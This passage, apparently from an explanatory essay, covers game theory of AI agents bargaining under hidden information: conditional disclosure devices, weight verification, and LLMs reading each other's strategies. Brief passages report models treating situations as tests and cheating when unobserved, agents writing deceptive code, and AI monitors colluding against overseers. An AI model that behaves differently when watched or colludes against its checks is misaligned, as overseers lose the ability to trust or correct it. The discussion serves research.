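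A party may also lose from one-sided inspection even if the inspection prevents a war. In the earlier example of hidden resolve, A made a final offer without knowing B's cost, and B expected about 0.278. If A could read B's cost exactly, it would always offer just enough to avoid a war. B's average share would then fall to 0.2, while A's would rise from 0.656 to 0.8. B would therefore refuse inspection unless A first promised it a better share.

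### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. Each player hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can take the other players' devices into account. The device selects the player's action and determines whether to reveal the player's private information to each of the others. In the weak-point example, B's device reveals everything if A's device has committed to offer a strong B at least 0.65 and not to attack. If A submits any other device, B's device reveals nothing and fights.

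Their main theorem is that an outcome is an equilibrium of some set of devices if the players could reach it together and each player, whatever its secret, gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their own secrets to it. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, so wars are avoidable in principle.

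Fey and Ramsay's result that hidden strength can make war unavoidable still holds for parties that can lie about their strength. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, a party can withhold its private information but can't falsify it, so a settlement doesn't have to give a weak party as much as a strong one.

The theorem assumes that each player can prove its private information, bind itself to a device and see what the other devices will do. The players must also share a source of random numbers and start from the same beliefs about how likely each secret is. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system meets these conditions. The theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. There may be many, and two agents could each insist on a different one.

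In the simplest version, each device cooperates only with the exact devices it expects, so two companies that wrote their programs separately would probably fail to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that simulates the other side and cooperates if the other side does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. This makes the program slightly exploitable. If u is the highest payoff in the game, a cheat can gain at most

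u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1).

With u = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.02.

The program must also be unable to detect how deep in a chain of simulations it is. If it could, a dishonest version could cooperate whenever someone was simulating it and cheat in the real game. This is a practical concern with language models, because Claude Opus 4.6 often treated a situation as a test without saying so.

Shared source code may also contain private information that its owner wanted to reveal only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the secrets in separate modules. AI negotiators already separate them to some extent, because the weights hold much of the strategy and the prompt holds the price limit. They also suggest a secure box in which each agent puts a copy of itself. The copies read each other completely, but they send out only what both sides' devices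 have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents.

### Is it the real model?

All these schemes rely on the inspected model being the one that will act. A company could hand over a weaker or friendlier version, or the real weights without the prompt that controls the model's behavior. It could also show the model that will negotiate and keep a stronger one for the court case.

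A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole weights file, can show that the weights match a version the company registered earlier, but not that this version is running in the negotiation or that no other version exists. A trusted third party could establish which version is running by storing the weights and running the agent for both sides, though the company could still have other models on its own computers.

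Even if an agent shares a genuine copy of its weights, other agents may be unable to read its strategy from them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that weights are a poor format for showing a strategy to another agent, because they are huge, have no obvious structure, and can express the same behaviour in many ways. They propose writing the strategy as ordinary source code and letting a language model interpret it.

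A network can also be designed to be readable. In the original MIT experiments, GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a Breakout-playing network without training it, and made only 815 of the 20,486 weights nonzero. Goworek and colleagues then had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translate that network back into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Ordinary training makes nearly every weight nonzero, so an inspector should not expect a trained negotiator to be this easy to read.

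An owner who wants the other side to believe in a limit could therefore put the final decision in a short program that accepts any offer above 50 and rejects the rest. The language model would handle the conversation, and the other side would read the program. The owner would still have to prove that nothing can override the program.

### Can language models read each other's strategies?

Programs have not always benefited from access to each other's source code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, but the top three finishers played at random without using it.

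Language models have made reading code much easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The models had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always did. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was meaningless. Strategies that used random choices were harder to predict.

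The researchers then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. The agents revised their programs after reading the opponent's previous version. Only the agents told to deceive where it would help often wrote code mainly to mislead a reader, and they did not score much better than their opponents. Over ten rounds of revision, the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code during play. A seller whose counterpart can read its program may therefore gain little by planting misleading code, at least in games this simple.

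Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. Nine of them took turns dividing a sum of money, and the one in control could either share it equally or keep everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the one in control would do. The best strategy shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always kept everything came last. Two other models agreed with more than 96% of Claude's decisions.

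In this game, receiving one share was worth about as much as giving up five, so Glass's agents lost a lot if others misread them as selfish, and they had a strong reason to make their strategies clear. They also could not bluff about their strategies, because the text that the others read was the strategy itself, whereas a real agent can publish a description of a generous strategy and follow a different one.

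Partial access may also help agents cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formal programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with only probabilistic information about which program they faced. The more they could learn about their opponent, the more cooperation they could sustain. The paper treats this as a danger, since AI systems that are supposed to check one another might cooperate against their overseers.

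### Why capable agents might still fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with very broad abilities, would use such methods to avoid damaging fights. AGIs could be much better than people at proving their intentions and binding themselves to agreements, but Clifton gives three reasons why they might fight anyway.

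Early AGIs may be opaque to each other, and building a more transparent successor takes time. An agent that spends a year building one could fall behind a rival that doesn't. AGIs may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent properly. The evidence so far fits this order, since language models already bluff in negotiations and no one has shown a reliable way to read their resolve.

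The third reason would apply even to very advanced systems. An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that the other side could discover it only by simulating the agent in many hypothetical disputes. That could take a huge amount of computation, and the other side might still doubt that it had received the real information. Language models already have a small version of this problem, because the exchange rates behind their choices change with the task.

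Even perfect disclosure wouldn't end some conflicts. Two agents might each commit to demanding 60% of a prize before learning what the other had done. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance on a further bargaining procedure to use whenever their commitments clash. An agent might also be less deterred by the losses from a fight because it values harm to its opponent. Training could encourage this by rewarding agents for beating others instead of for their own results.

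Clifton also warns that partial progress could make matters worse, because agents that become better at proving they will carry out a threat may make more threats, some of which will fail and lead to fights. This is consistent with the finding that more transparency increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs there used what they learned to reward cooperation, but an agent that can prove its resolve may use the proof to demand more.
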